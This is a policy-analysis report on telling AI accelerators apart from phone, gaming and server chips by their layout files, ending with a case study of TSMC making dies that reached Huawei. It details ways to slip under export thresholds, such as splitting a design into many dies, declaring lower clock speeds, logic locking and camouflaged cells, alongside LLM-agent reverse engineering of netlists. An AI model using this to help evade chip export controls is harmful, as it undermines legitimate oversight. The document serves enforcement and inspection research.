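Most new phone processors contain matrix multipliers for running AI models, such as those that edit photos or transcribe speech. Having matrix multipliers therefore isn't enough to make a chip an AI accelerator in any useful sense, so a rule has to set a minimum number of them.

Suppose the AI block performs 100 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which is high for a phone. Its TPP is 800. If the graphics unit and main processor cores add 200, the chip's total TPP is 1,000. On a die of 110 square millimeters, the performance density would be about 9. That is well above the 5.92 in paragraph a.2, but the chip isn't covered because its total TPP is below 1,600. Even if the total passed 1,600, the exemption for chips not intended for data centers would apply until it reached 4,800.

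A chip's layout largely determines whether it can be a leading AI accelerator. Someone could raise a phone processor's clock speed a little, but it would still have too few multipliers. Its memory connection is also far too slow, since phones typically move less than 100 gigabytes a second between processor and memory, compared with 4,800 for the H200. A buyer could match the TPP of one H200 with about 16 of these phone chips, but would struggle to train a large model on them.

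General-purpose server processors come closer to counting as AI chips, because many now have their own matrix units and their total speed keeps rising. CSET reports that the US controls already cover some central processing units, the main processors in ordinary computers and servers.

### Reconfigurable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the buyer sets up after purchase by loading a configuration file. Its layout is a grid of small logic blocks, memories and fixed multipliers, joined by programmable wiring. This layout does not determine what the chip does. The same chip can control a radar or run an AI model, and the buyer can change its function by loading a new file.

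BIS includes these devices in 3A090 if they meet the thresholds, so their potential performance determines whether they are covered. The fixed multipliers in a device with 10,000 sixteen-bit multipliers running at 0.8 gigahertz provide a TPP of 256. But users can also build multipliers out of the general logic blocks, so counting only the fixed ones understates the device's potential TPP. A reviewer could calculate an upper bound by finding out how many logic blocks one multiplier takes and assuming that the user devotes every available block to multiplication. This might greatly overstate practical performance, because the multipliers would also need wiring and memory.

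BIS also lists processors that compute inside their memory. These can perform many multiplications but may have no separate multipliers to count. Their type still depends on the layout, but a reviewer has to know what to look for.

### Processors split into several dies

Some accelerators consist of several dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA took this approach in its Blackwell processors, introduced in 2024, after its dies had grown almost to the largest printable size. Smaller dies are also more likely to be free of defects. Blackwell's dies exchange data over a custom link so they can work as one processor.

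For a package with several dies, the US definition adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of every processing unit and the area of all the logic dies that count. The thresholds therefore apply to the whole package, but an inspector at the foundry sees only the individual dies.

If the 800-square-millimeter die from the earlier example, running at 1.5 gigahertz, were split into four equal dies of 200 square millimeters, each would have a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 15. That TPP is below 4,800, but the density puts each die in paragraph a.2 if the company is making it for data centers. A company that declared the die to be a graphics processor for laptops could still claim the exemption.

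Suppose a processor with a TPP of 12,000 were split into eight equal dies of 100 square millimeters, about the size of a phone processor. Each die would have a TPP of 1,500, below the lowest threshold in the entry, so none of the eight would need a license as a data center chip, even though together they would make up the whole processor. This example is simplified, because the links between dies take up area and power, and eight dies would probably perform somewhat worse than one large die. But companies already sell accelerators with more than eight dies.

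In these cases, the chip's type depends on its packaging. The layout can still show that a die is meant to be joined to others, because the links between dies need many closely spaced connections. A reviewer could treat any die with such links as suspect, but ordinary laptop and server processors use them too, so the links alone wouldn't prove that the die is for an AI chip. The reviewer would also need to know how many dies go into each package, and someone would have to check that number at the packaging house.

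The opposite problem arises with accelerators that occupy a whole wafer, such as the Wafer-Scale Engine from the American company Cerebras. The foundry connects the repeated copies of the pattern instead of leaving them to be sawn apart, so a reviewer who took one copy for the whole chip would underestimate its TPP by a factor of more than 80. *Whack-a-Chip* notes that the revised US controls cover the Wafer-Scale Engine.

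### Definitions that a layout can settle

A treaty or law doesn't have to copy the US definition. If its drafters want inspectors to work from designs, they can define chip type by one of several properties that the design determines.

The drafters could keep total processing performance (TPP) as the metric but calculate it at the highest clock speed the circuit can sustain. Before tape-out, designers estimate this speed with timing software, using the layout and the foundry's data on its transistors. The speed also depends on voltage and temperature, and a determined owner could raise it with a higher voltage and better cooling, so the rule would have to specify the operating conditions. A chip's type would then depend on both its design and the manufacturing process. That is good enough for design review, because each layout is tied to one process.

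This method relies on difficult software and the foundry's confidential data. The reviewer might also have to trust the designer's account of which circuit paths limit the chip's speed. A simpler rule would be to assume the same high speed for every chip.

**Total multipliers.** If every chip is assumed to run at 3 gigahertz, somewhat faster than today's large accelerators, TPP depends only on the number and bit length of the multipliers. A TPP of 4,800 then corresponds to 50,000 sixteen-bit multipliers, or 100,000 eight-bit ones. The die in the example has 250,000 sixteen-bit multipliers, five times the limit. Its owner can't bring it under the limit by slowing it down or disabling units.

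The RTX 4090's TPP and advertised speed of about 2.5 gigahertz imply roughly 65,000 sixteen-bit multipliers, which would put it over the limit. If the phone processor's AI block reaches its 100 trillion operations per second at 1.5 gigahertz, it has about 33,000 eight-bit multipliers. That is a third of the limit, which leaves room for growth. A limit based on a TPP of 1,600 would work much less well, because the AI block alone would reach it at 3 gigahertz.

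The drawback is that some slow chips would count as restricted. A processor with 60,000 sixteen-bit multipliers that never ran faster than 1 gigahertz would have a TPP of 1,920, but the rule would assign it 5,760. Its maker could redesign it with fewer multipliers and a higher clock speed, or accept whatever monitoring applied to AI chips. Neither option seems unreasonable if the rule affected few products, but it would be harder to defend if it covered every large gaming card.

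A multiplier limit must also account for chips split into several dies. If the limit applied to each die separately, the eight-die version of the example would pass, with about 31,000 sixteen-bit multipliers per die. Drafters could set a lower limit for dies with links to other dies, or count multipliers per package and require evidence from the packaging house.

**Memory interfaces.** AI accelerators need to move data quickly, and the circuits that connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory are part of its layout. Each stack needs more than a thousand data connections, so nobody can add the interface after fabrication. A rule could restrict any processor with this interface, or only those with more than a certain number of them. This would separate NVIDIA's top data center processors from its gaming cards more cleanly than a TPP limit does.

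A rule based only on high-bandwidth memory would also miss some accelerators. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Intel's best data center graphics processors in 2022 and 2024 used GDDR memory, as gaming cards do. Cerebras puts its fast memory on the wafer itself. The rule could also include chips that aren't AI accelerators, since some FPGAs and processors for network equipment have a high-bandwidth memory interface. And it could encourage designers to find other ways to feed data to their multipliers.

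Combining the measures would probably work better than choosing one. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025) tested this on chips under export controls. Adding limits on a chip's architecture to the existing performance measures predicted how fast it would run AI workloads much better than theoretical speed alone did, with a spread in performance up to 42.4 times narrower. The paper also proposes rules that would let companies make gaming chips whose architecture limits their AI performance.

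For design review, a rule could permit any die with fewer than 50,000 16-bit multipliers (or the equivalent at other bit lengths), no high-bandwidth memory interface and no links for joining it to other large dies. The phone processor would pass. The H100's die would fail, however NVIDIA intended to configure it. The RTX 4090's die would fail on multipliers but pass on memory, and the rule's writers would have to decide whether that should make it an AI chip.

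## What a layout reveals about a chip's function

In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues call AI chips "easily differentiated" from smartphone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and specialized matrix-multiply components, but add that chip designs will change over time. The notes don't explain how an inspector would find these features in a layout, which doesn't show the memory itself. Phone processors also have matrix multipliers, and large graphics and server processors have even more in common with AI accelerators.

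A reviewer can learn more about a chip by reading its layout file more closely. *Analytical Cost Metrics* (2018), which covers methods for estimating chip area, distinguishes coarse reverse engineering, which only marks out a chip's main functional blocks, from fine-grained work, which recovers the individual logic gates and their connections. It describes the coarse work as the "relatively easier task".

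A design review could be shallow or deep. In a shallow review, the reviewer measures the die, counts its transistors and memory cells, and looks for repeated arithmetic blocks and for the circuits that connect the die to HBM or other dies. In a deep review, the reviewer rebuilds the netlist and works out what each block computes.

### Shallow reading

A reviewer can measure die area from the outer edge of the top cell. Software can count transistors by finding each place where a strip of conductor crosses a strip of active silicon, but it needs the foundry's table of layers to identify the two materials.

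Memory cells are even easier to count. Most fast on-chip memory is made up of copies of one tiny circuit, usually with six transistors, that stores a single bit. The foundry normally designs this circuit itself, and its customers all use the same few versions, so software can search for the known shapes and count the copies even if the designer has removed every name from the file. A billion copies would store 125 megabytes.

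These totals separate small chips from large ones but don't show what a large chip is for. A high-end phone processor has around 20 billion transistors. The H100's die has 80 billion, and the die in the RTX 4090 gaming card has 76 billion. Server processors can have as much on-chip memory as accelerators do.

A low transistor count doesn't rule out a restricted chip either. A textbook 16-bit multiplier takes about 2,400 logic gates, or roughly 10,000 transistors. Suppose the adder and registers around it bring a complete multiply-accumulate unit to 20,000 transistors. A rule restricting chips with at least 50,000 such units would then apply to a die with only a billion transistors in those units, a twentieth of the number in a phone processor. The reviewer therefore has to find the arithmetic units and estimate how many there are.

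Repetition in a layout helps reveal a chip's function. Wong and colleagues describe how designers break each functional block into smaller elements they can repeat across the chip. The H100's die has 144 copies of its main processing cluster. In an ordinary design file, these might appear as one cell with 144 references to it. If the designer has flattened the file, software can still find the copies by comparing parts of the layout.

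Inside a cluster, the reviewer would look for areas of dense logic next to small memories. Dividing the area of that logic by the typical size of a multiply-accumulate unit gives a rough count of the units. The count could easily be off by a factor of two, because a unit's size depends on which number formats it handles and how fast it has to run. Some of the logic will also serve other functions.

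The connections to memory are harder to mistake. The H100's die has room to connect six stacks of HBM with 1,024 data lines each, for a total of 6,144. The RTX 4090's die has 384 data lines to its memory, and a typical phone processor has 64. Each line needs its own contact on the surface of the die and its own driver circuit underneath. A designer can't disguise 6,000 lines as 384, and a reviewer can count them without understanding how the processor works. Links between dies also need many closely spaced contacts, but ordinary server processors have such links too.

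### Recognizing licensed blocks

Chip companies already use software that identifies blocks in a layout, mainly to track licensed designs. Companies that license out blocks use it to help collect royalties, and their customers use it to check that they have the right version. A reviewer could use the same software to look for HBM interfaces, which companies can license as ready-made blocks.

The simplest method is to label the blocks. Accellera's *Soft IP Tagging* (2013), a standard from a chip-design industry body, defines text tags that stay with a licensed block from its source code to the final GDSII file. A tag gives the vendor, product and version, and the foundry can run a program that lists every tag in a submitted file. The keywords include ECCN, the usual abbreviation for an export control classification number, such as 3A090, so the design file already has a place where a block's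 export category could go.

But anyone who can edit the file can change or delete a tag. Accellera warns that the tagging mechanism "is not secure" and intends it for honest users and vendors. The Accellera group that wrote the standard is now inactive.

Other tools look at the shapes. Semiconductor Engineering describes one from the design-software company Siemens EDA that finds every copy of a licensed block in a finished layout, even if someone has renamed it, and reports any differences from the vendor's original. Silvaco, another software company, sells a program that scans a design for licensed blocks before tape-out. According to Silvaco's *System and Method for IP Fingerprinting and IP DNA Analysis*, the program stores a 75-byte fingerprint for each file in a block and can make one without altering the design.

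Foundries are well placed to do this kind of matching because many vendors give the full layouts of their blocks only to foundries, according to the patent *System and method for performing intellectual property merge*.

But all of these tools need an original to compare with. They could find a licensed memory interface, but not a multiplier that NVIDIA or Huawei designed for its own use, and the parts that make a chip an accelerator are likely to be a company's own designs. A reviewer could build a library from the blocks of every accelerator they inspected. The library would become less useful as companies moved to new manufacturing processes, since they would have to redraw the blocks.

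Recognition is less developed for analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages and include parts of the memory and chip-to-chip interfaces. *Inspector* (2026) notes that engineers still analyze analog GDSII files manually or with rigid scripts. Its system uses an image-recognition network to identify components in pictures of the layout and a language model to answer an engineer's questions about them.

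### Deep reading

Most research on reading chips starts from a finished chip, which has to be treated with acid, polished and imaged with an electron microscope. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that 87 dealt mainly with extracting a netlist from a physical chip. That research lags well behind the industry, and only four of the papers covered chips at 22 nanometers or below. This gap matters much less for design review, because a reviewer with the design file already has the exact shapes and can skip the imaging.

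The reviewer's software starts by identifying the logic gates. If the file still contains cells from the foundry's library, the software only has to look them up. If the designer has flattened the file, the software matches groups of shapes against the library. Designers draw some circuits by hand, especially fast ones, and these may not match anything in the library. *CRESS* (2026), which rates how vulnerable chips are to reverse engineering, describes a slower method that divides a netlist of individual transistors into gates.

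Next, the software traces the wires from gate to gate through every metal layer, much as the foundry's own layout-versus-schematic check does. Mistakes tend to show up in the resulting netlist. Tommasone and colleagues search it for wires that no gate drives, wires that several gates drive at once, and gates that appear to drive the power supply. Each shows where the software misread the layout.

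The result is an accurate list of perhaps billions of gates that doesn't show which ones belong together. Software can group them in several ways. Gates in the same block usually have more connections with each other than with the rest of the chip, and usually sit close together. The bits of a 16-bit number tend to go through the same processing, so the software can look for 16 similar pieces of logic that share a control signal.

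The software then has to work out what each group of gates does. Adders and multipliers contain distinctive patterns of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The software can also change one input at a time and record which outputs change. In a multiplier, the lowest input bits can affect nearly every output bit, while the highest affect fewer. Once the software identifies a block as a likely multiplier, a formal checker can prove whether it multiplies correctly for all possible inputs.

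Karadağ and colleagues list two later steps, recovering the chip's overall algorithm and interpreting it in context. They criticize the field for neglecting both, because finding a security flaw requires them. A reviewer who only wants to know the chip's type can mostly do without them, because finding and counting the multipliers requires only the steps that researchers have studied most.

### Experiments on small circuits

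Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues (2021), in *GNN-RE*, trained a graph neural network to label each gate in a netlist as part of an adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator or control circuit. The network treats the netlist as a set of points and links, where each gate is a point and each wire is a link. It starts with a short description of every gate, including the types of gate within two links of it. It then repeatedly combines each gate's description with those of its neighbors and uses the result to choose the gate's label.

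The largest dataset contained 37 designs with 104,727 gates. The network trained on about 96,000 of these gates and was tested on 6,538 from designs it had not seen. Across the experiments, it labeled an average of 98.82 percent of gates correctly. Unlike earlier machine-learning methods, it did not need the netlist to be divided into blocks first. But the designs consisted almost entirely of the five kinds of circuit it was learning to recognize. A real chip also contains a lot of logic that fits none of these labels.

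Later work has extended this method and found weaknesses in it. *ReVEAL* (2025) uses a graph network to infer which architecture a designer chose for a multiplier, even after software has optimized the circuit. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) finds the registers that hold a circuit's state, and can handle netlists with millions of gates.

However, in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, Zhao and Shamsi (2022) found that rewriting a circuit without changing what it does can make such networks less accurate, because they learn what multipliers usually look like rather than testing whether a circuit multiplies. In *AppGNN*, accuracy fell from 98 percent to 53 percent on circuits with approximate arithmetic, which gives slightly wrong answers to save chip area and power. AI models tolerate small errors, so a reviewer could find approximate multipliers in an accelerator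 whose designer isn't hiding anything. A graph network trained only on exact multipliers might miss them.

Language-model agents, which can run software tools and correct their own mistakes, have since gone further. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, gave agents netlists with every name removed and asked them to write readable circuit code with the same function. Their system, LOCA, divides the netlist into pieces that each contain all the logic feeding a group of related registers. An agent rewrites each piece, and a formal checker proves the rewrite equivalent or returns a counterexample.

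A word-for-word copy of the netlist would also pass that check, so Efe and colleagues added a measure of compression:

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the recovered code / Boolean operators in the netlist)

A copy has an R of 0. If an agent recognizes a chain of gates as a counter and writes "counter + 1", the operators for those gates disappear and R rises. A run counted as a success if the code was provably equivalent and R was above 60 percent.

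LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 model-design pairs, compared with 6 when a model was given the whole netlist at once. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, succeeding on the largest in one of four attempts. An earlier version recovered a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one of two attempts, for about $25. It also recovered a 570-gate multiply-accumulate unit, the kind of circuit an accelerator repeats many thousands of times.

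Factors other than size also made circuits hard to recover. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the main comparison, failed all ten attempts at a controller with just 111 gates, while GPT-6.1-sol recovered it every time.

Efe and colleagues also checked whether the models were just remembering public designs by altering the behavior of a well-known serial controller. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the whole netlist, recovered the original in four of five replies but failed all five times on the altered version. With LOCA, even Haiku recovered the altered design in three of three runs. This result is encouraging for design review because the chips that matter most will be unpublished.

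*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find eight defects planted in a circuit, given its specification and either its layout or its netlist. The main test circuit had 2,072 cells, with its internal names removed and the order of its cells shuffled. For the layout, the agents had the process design kit but no program for extracting the netlist, so they wrote their own. GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in two of four valid runs from the layout and three of five from the netlist. The median time was 37 minutes from the layout and 25 from the netlist. The samples are too small to show whether layouts are harder, but the agents could clearly read them.

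The agent sometimes succeeded without understanding the circuit. In an earlier round, with longer instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent a third of its tool calls analyzing the netlist. After Zhou and colleagues shortened the instructions and described the circuit as a black box, that share fell to 2 percent and the pass rate hardly changed. The agent was mostly comparing the circuit's behavior with the specification. In design review, this would be a poor substitute for reading the netlist, because the party under suspicion supplies the specification.

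In another test, closer to what a reviewer would do, Zhou and colleagues built a small accelerator for softmax, a function that AI models use to turn scores into probabilities. They laid out its roughly 1,900 gates with an academic design kit for a 7-nanometer process and gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the layout. In under ten minutes, the model extracted the netlist, corrected an error in its own extraction, identified the circuit's main operations, and wrote code that matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

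The model provider's safety filter stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the defect-finding task, because reverse engineering a chip can look like an attack. An inspectorate that relied on a commercial model would probably need special access.

Results in the wider literature warrant some caution. Karadağ and colleagues found that only 31 of the 187 papers they examined came with publicly available data or tools, and they could reproduce the key results of just seven. They also criticize the field for assuming error-free netlists, which is unrealistic for someone photographing a chip but fairly close to the truth for someone with the design file.

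### From thousands of gates to billions

The H100's die has 80 billion transistors, or perhaps 10 billion gates. That is about 2 million times the size of the largest circuit that LOCA's final version recovered, and nearly 500,000 times the size of the 80386. According to Wong and colleagues, AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors across its 12 logic dies, an average of 27 billion per die.

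Repetition closes much of this gap. Suppose half of a 10-billion-gate die consists of 144 identical clusters of about 35 million gates each. The reviewer could read one cluster and check that the other 143 are copies. One cluster is still about 1,700 times the size of the 80386 circuit. If LOCA worked on it at the same cost per gate, which nobody has shown, reading the cluster would cost about $42,000, compared with $12 million for reading every gate on the die.

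A reviewer doesn't need readable code for the whole cluster, though, only for the small unit they're looking for. A multiplier with 2,400 gates is within the range of circuits that researchers have already recovered and proved equivalent. The hard part is finding thousands of these multipliers among millions of other gates.

Labeling every gate with a graph network seems feasible for a chip with 10 billion gates. Alrahis and colleagues needed 1,090 seconds on one 24-core computer to prepare 104,727 gates for the network. At that rate, preparing 10 billion gates would take about 3.3 years on one such computer, or one day on 1,200 of them.

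Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. In the small tests, the network mislabeled 1.18 percent of gates on average. At that rate, it would mislabel 118 million gates on a chip with 10 billion, enough for about 49,000 multipliers at 2,400 gates each. In the worst case, a chip with no multipliers could appear to have almost reached the limit of 50,000.

In practice, the errors would be scattered and wouldn't form complete multipliers. But a gate count alone would be unreliable, so the reviewer should count only blocks that a formal checker has confirmed. This would exclude false multipliers but could also exclude real ones that the network had labeled incompletely, so the reviewer would also want to examine any large area of unexplained logic.

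### Designs that hide their function

Chip designers worry that a foundry or a competitor will copy their circuits. Researchers have published several techniques to prevent this, and all of them would also make design review harder.

Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key. For example, a designer can insert an XOR gate in a wire and connect its other input to one bit of the key. The XOR gate passes the signal unchanged if the bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The layout shows the gate but not the bit, which the designer loads into the chip's memory after manufacture. A foundry that copied the layout without the key would make chips that gave wrong answers.

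Efe and colleagues tested locks of this type with 8-bit and 16-bit keys. In eight runs, LOCA recovered code for the locked circuit, but never the key or the original design. GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 replies, but an attacker without a working chip couldn't tell which guesses were right.

A reviewer can identify a chip's type much more easily than a copier can reproduce its design. Locking a multiplier leaves most of its gates in place, and whether the chip has arithmetic circuits matters more to the reviewer than their exact function. Alrahis and colleagues found that traditional logic locking did not meaningfully affect how accurately their neural network labeled gates. The reviewer could also require the key before approving the design. Even if the customer supplied a false key, the multipliers would have to be on the die for any key to switch them on.

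Camouflaged cells are logic gates that look alike under a microscope but do different things. Efe and colleagues imitated them by falsely labeling the cell types in a netlist, for example by marking an AND gate as an OR gate. For a circuit with only 43 gates, 379 interpretations remained possible after they had used simulation to rule out as many as they could.

Camouflaging cells protects a design from people who take finished chips apart. It doesn't hide much from the foundry, which has to know which version of each cell to make. The difference between two camouflaged cells must appear somewhere in the design file or the process instructions. A reviewer could look it up with the foundry's cooperation, but one who had the design file without trusted process information could be misled.

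Other designers leave part of the chip programmable and load its function after manufacture, as in an FPGA, so the layout doesn't show what that part will do. *Titan* (Mankali, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) uses graph neural networks to test the security of large-scale obfuscation, which hides much more of a circuit than a few key gates do.

Hiding a chip's function in these ways can make the chip larger or slower. One extra XOR gate takes up almost no space, but a signal in a fast multiplier might pass through only 20 or so gates per clock tick, so adding one to the slowest path could slow the chip by several percent. A cell designed to look like any of several gates is larger and slower than the simplest of them. One of the methods Zhou and colleagues tried for rearranging a circuit to hide its structure added up to 25 percent to the area, and it didn't clearly slow the agents down. Efe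 and colleagues tested five ways of disguising a circuit without changing its function, and LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs.

Programmable logic has the largest penalty in area and speed. It typically takes tens of times the area of the same circuit in fixed gates and runs several times slower. Assuming a factor of 30, multiply-accumulate units that need a billion transistors in fixed form, say 50,000 of them, would need the area of about 30 billion in programmable logic, which is more than a whole phone processor. The grid of programmable blocks would also be easy to recognize, and a reviewer could treat it as if it consisted entirely of multipliers.

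The same approach could work for any block that the designer refused to explain. At 20,000 transistors per unit, a hidden block of 100 million transistors could hold at most about 5,000 multiply-accumulate units. That is a tenth of the limit, so a rule could let each customer keep up to 100 million transistors per die secret.

Much of the research on hidden circuits concerns hardware Trojans, malicious changes that may involve only a few hundred gates. Finding one among billions of gates is very hard, and a single missed Trojan can defeat the inspection. An undeclared accelerator is a much larger target. Its 50,000 multipliers would need around 120 million gates, more than 100,000 times as many as a 1,000-gate Trojan.

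A cheater would have less than the whole die to hide. The multipliers alone might take up a few percent of a large die, or about 5 percent of a phone processor. Much of an accelerator's remaining area goes to the memories, wires and external connections that supply the multipliers with data. If a designer left these out to avoid suspicion, the multipliers would be idle most of the time. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check the memory interface and on-chip memory as well as the arithmetic, because a cheater would have to disguise all of them without making the chip unusable.

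### Accelerators, graphics chips and server chips

None of these experiments tested whether software or people could classify a whole commercial chip, so neither depth of reading has a measured error rate. Differences between known chips give some idea of what to expect.

| Die | Area (square millimeters) | Transistors | Data lines to memory | 16-bit multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone processor | 110 | 20 billion | 64 | 17,000 |
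| RTX 4090 | 609 | 76 billion | 384 | 74,000 |
| H100 | 814 | 80 billion | 6,144 | Over 250,000 |

The phone's figure covers only its AI block and counts two eight-bit multipliers as one sixteen-bit multiplier. The RTX 4090's figure includes the units that NVIDIA disables.

Suppose a shallow reading gives the number of multipliers to within a factor of two. The estimate for the phone processor would fall between 8,500 and 34,000, below a limit of 50,000, and the estimate for the H100 would be 125,000 or more, well above it. The estimate for the RTX 4090 could fall anywhere from 37,000 to 148,000, so the reviewer couldn't tell which side of the limit it was on. A deep reading accurate to within 10 or 20 percent would be enough to tell.

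A reviewer can distinguish an H100 from an RTX 4090 by the memory connections, without analyzing the layout in detail, because the H100 has 16 times as many data lines. This is probably the most reliable test available for today's leading accelerators. For accelerators without HBM, a reviewer would have to count multipliers, and the accuracy of the result would depend on how well they interpreted the layout.

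Server processors are harder to classify. The matrix unit in each of Intel's recent server cores can do 1,024 eight-bit multiply-accumulate operations per clock tick, so a processor with 64 of these cores has about 66,000 eight-bit multipliers in its matrix units, and one with 128 cores has about 131,000. The equivalent limit is 100,000, so two products built from nearly the same core would fall on opposite sides of it. A shallow reading can count the cores easily, because they are large and identical, but the reviewer also needs a deep reading of at least one core to learn what is inside.

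Intel has sold a server processor, the Xeon Max, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its package. It has up to 56 cores, whose matrix units contain about 57,000 eight-bit multipliers in total, well under the limit. A reviewer who relied on the memory interface would flag it as an accelerator, even though it would pass a multiplier count. With enough time to read one core, a reviewer could report that it was a general-purpose processor with unusually fast memory.

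## How TSMC came to make Huawei's AI dies

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made an estimated two to three million AI accelerator dies that probably went to Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC had the layout of the die before it made the first wafer. This is the only large publicly known case in which a foundry had the design of a restricted AI chip and made it anyway, so it is the best available evidence on whether a design review would have worked.

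### Orders and discovery

Huawei designs its own AI accelerators, called Ascend. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, but says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, after the United States tightened its restrictions. US rules apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because the machines there include US technology. According to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), the rules bar TSMC from making any chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a US license.

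The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. In a letter from its chairman to the head of BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. According to the letter, Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own products, then diverted them.

The discovery came from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings. On October 9, 2024, according to Asia Times, it reported finding an Ascend 910B processor on one of Huawei's cards for training AI models. A die in the processor's package had come from TSMC. Analysts can often tell which foundry made a die because each foundry has its own wiring layers and memory cells. TechInsights alerted TSMC before publishing, a source told Reuters in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), and TSMC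 then notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC says it also notified Taiwan's authorities that month.

By October 26, TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose orders matched the die in the 910B, according to two people quoted by Reuters in Daily Sabah (2024). Sophgo said the next day that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo and 15 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, according to the Taipei Times and Verdict. It also listed PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that PowerAir might have helped divert TSMC chips to Huawei.

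In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC said in a statement quoted by Notebookcheck that these were the same dies as a year earlier and that it had not resumed production. If so, Huawei was still building or selling processors from its stock long after TSMC stopped making the dies. A teardown can expose a diversion but can't recover the dies, which is the main reason to check before fabrication.

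TSMC has apparently not yet paid a penalty. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that one could reach $1 billion or more, because the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. That is consistent with the House committee's figure of roughly $500 million for Sophgo's wafers, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Notebookcheck reported that TSMC had been fined, but the committee still called the fine "potential" in its August 2026 letter, and neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department had announced a settlement by late November.

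The final penalty could be much smaller than the maximum. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of unlicensed sales to Huawei, or half their value (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). At the same proportion, TSMC would pay about $250 million.

The Commerce Department has not published a settlement with TSMC, or the letter that normally opens a case and gives the dates and value of the alleged violations. Outsiders therefore have no official account of what Sophgo declared or how TSMC checked it.

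### How many dies TSMC made

Neither TSMC nor the US government has published a count, so all the figures are outside estimates. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations of more than 2 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Huawei got enough dies for about a million Ascend 910C processors. Each 910C contains two, so this also comes to about 2 million.

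The value of the orders provides a rough check on these estimates. At $10,000 per wafer, a plausible price for a 7-nanometer process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Three million dies would be 60 per wafer, and two million would be 40. About 60 very large dies fit on a wafer, before any are lost to defects, so either estimate is believable.

Reviewers might ignore a product with orders below 170 wafers, but Sophgo's orders would have come to roughly 300 times that. Three million working dies would make 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C performs about 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, and NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion, so on paper the 910Cs would equal more than a million H100s.

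### What TSMC says it can see

In its annual report for 2024, published six months after it notified the authorities, TSMC wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products and for what. It said it therefore could not be sure that nobody would divert its chips. TSMC repeated this in the next year's report and added that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which foundries "may not be able to verify independently."

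The argument about later use is hard to dispute. A foundry ships wafers or dies to its customer or to a packaging house, and has no routine way to track them afterwards. Sometimes it doesn't deal directly with the chip's designer. According to TSMC's 2024 report, it has 29 partners that provide design services and eight "value chain aggregators", which take other companies' chips through design, manufacture and packaging. But the House committee describes Sophgo as TSMC's own customer, so in this case TSMC at least knew which company was placing the order.

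The argument about performance is weaker, because a foundry could look for arithmetic units and memory interfaces in the design file if it had a reason to. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC checks the file only against the rules of its manufacturing process and can't determine at any point who developed a chip or where it will go. But this is the reporter's description, not TSMC's, and it covers only the checks needed to manufacture the chip.

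### Whether the design gave the chip away

TSMC may have made the dies because nobody could have told from the layout that they were for a restricted AI accelerator. Or the layout may have made this clear enough, but either nobody examined it for that purpose or the examination went no further than what Sophgo declared.

The export rules are the best support for the idea that the layout was uninformative. The US performance measure depends on clock speed, so a customer could have declared a lower speed, and a reviewer with only the layout might not have been able to disprove it. Until late 2023, a customer could also have stayed outside the rules by declaring slow connections to other chips.

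Sophgo was also a believable customer for an accelerator, since it sells its own AI processors. Unless someone had left a name in the design file that pointed to Huawei, a reviewer who correctly identified the chip's type would still not have known who was behind the order.

But the type of chip alone should have been enough to stop production or at least prompt questions, because Sophgo was a Chinese company and TSMC needed a license to make a restricted AI chip for any such customer. Heim argues that since the design was for AI applications, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially when it might end up with Huawei.

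The performance of the finished processor supports Heim. If two dies together perform 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, each performs 390 trillion, or 195 trillion multiply-accumulates. That gives each die a TPP of 2 × 195 × 16 = 6,240, above the US limit of 4,800. Even at 3 gigahertz, a die would need 65,000 sixteen-bit multipliers, and at a realistic, lower clock speed it would need more. A reviewer who counted them could have calculated an upper limit on the die's performance without relying on anything Sophgo said. Splitting the processor into two dies didn't help disguise it, because each die exceeded the limit on its own.

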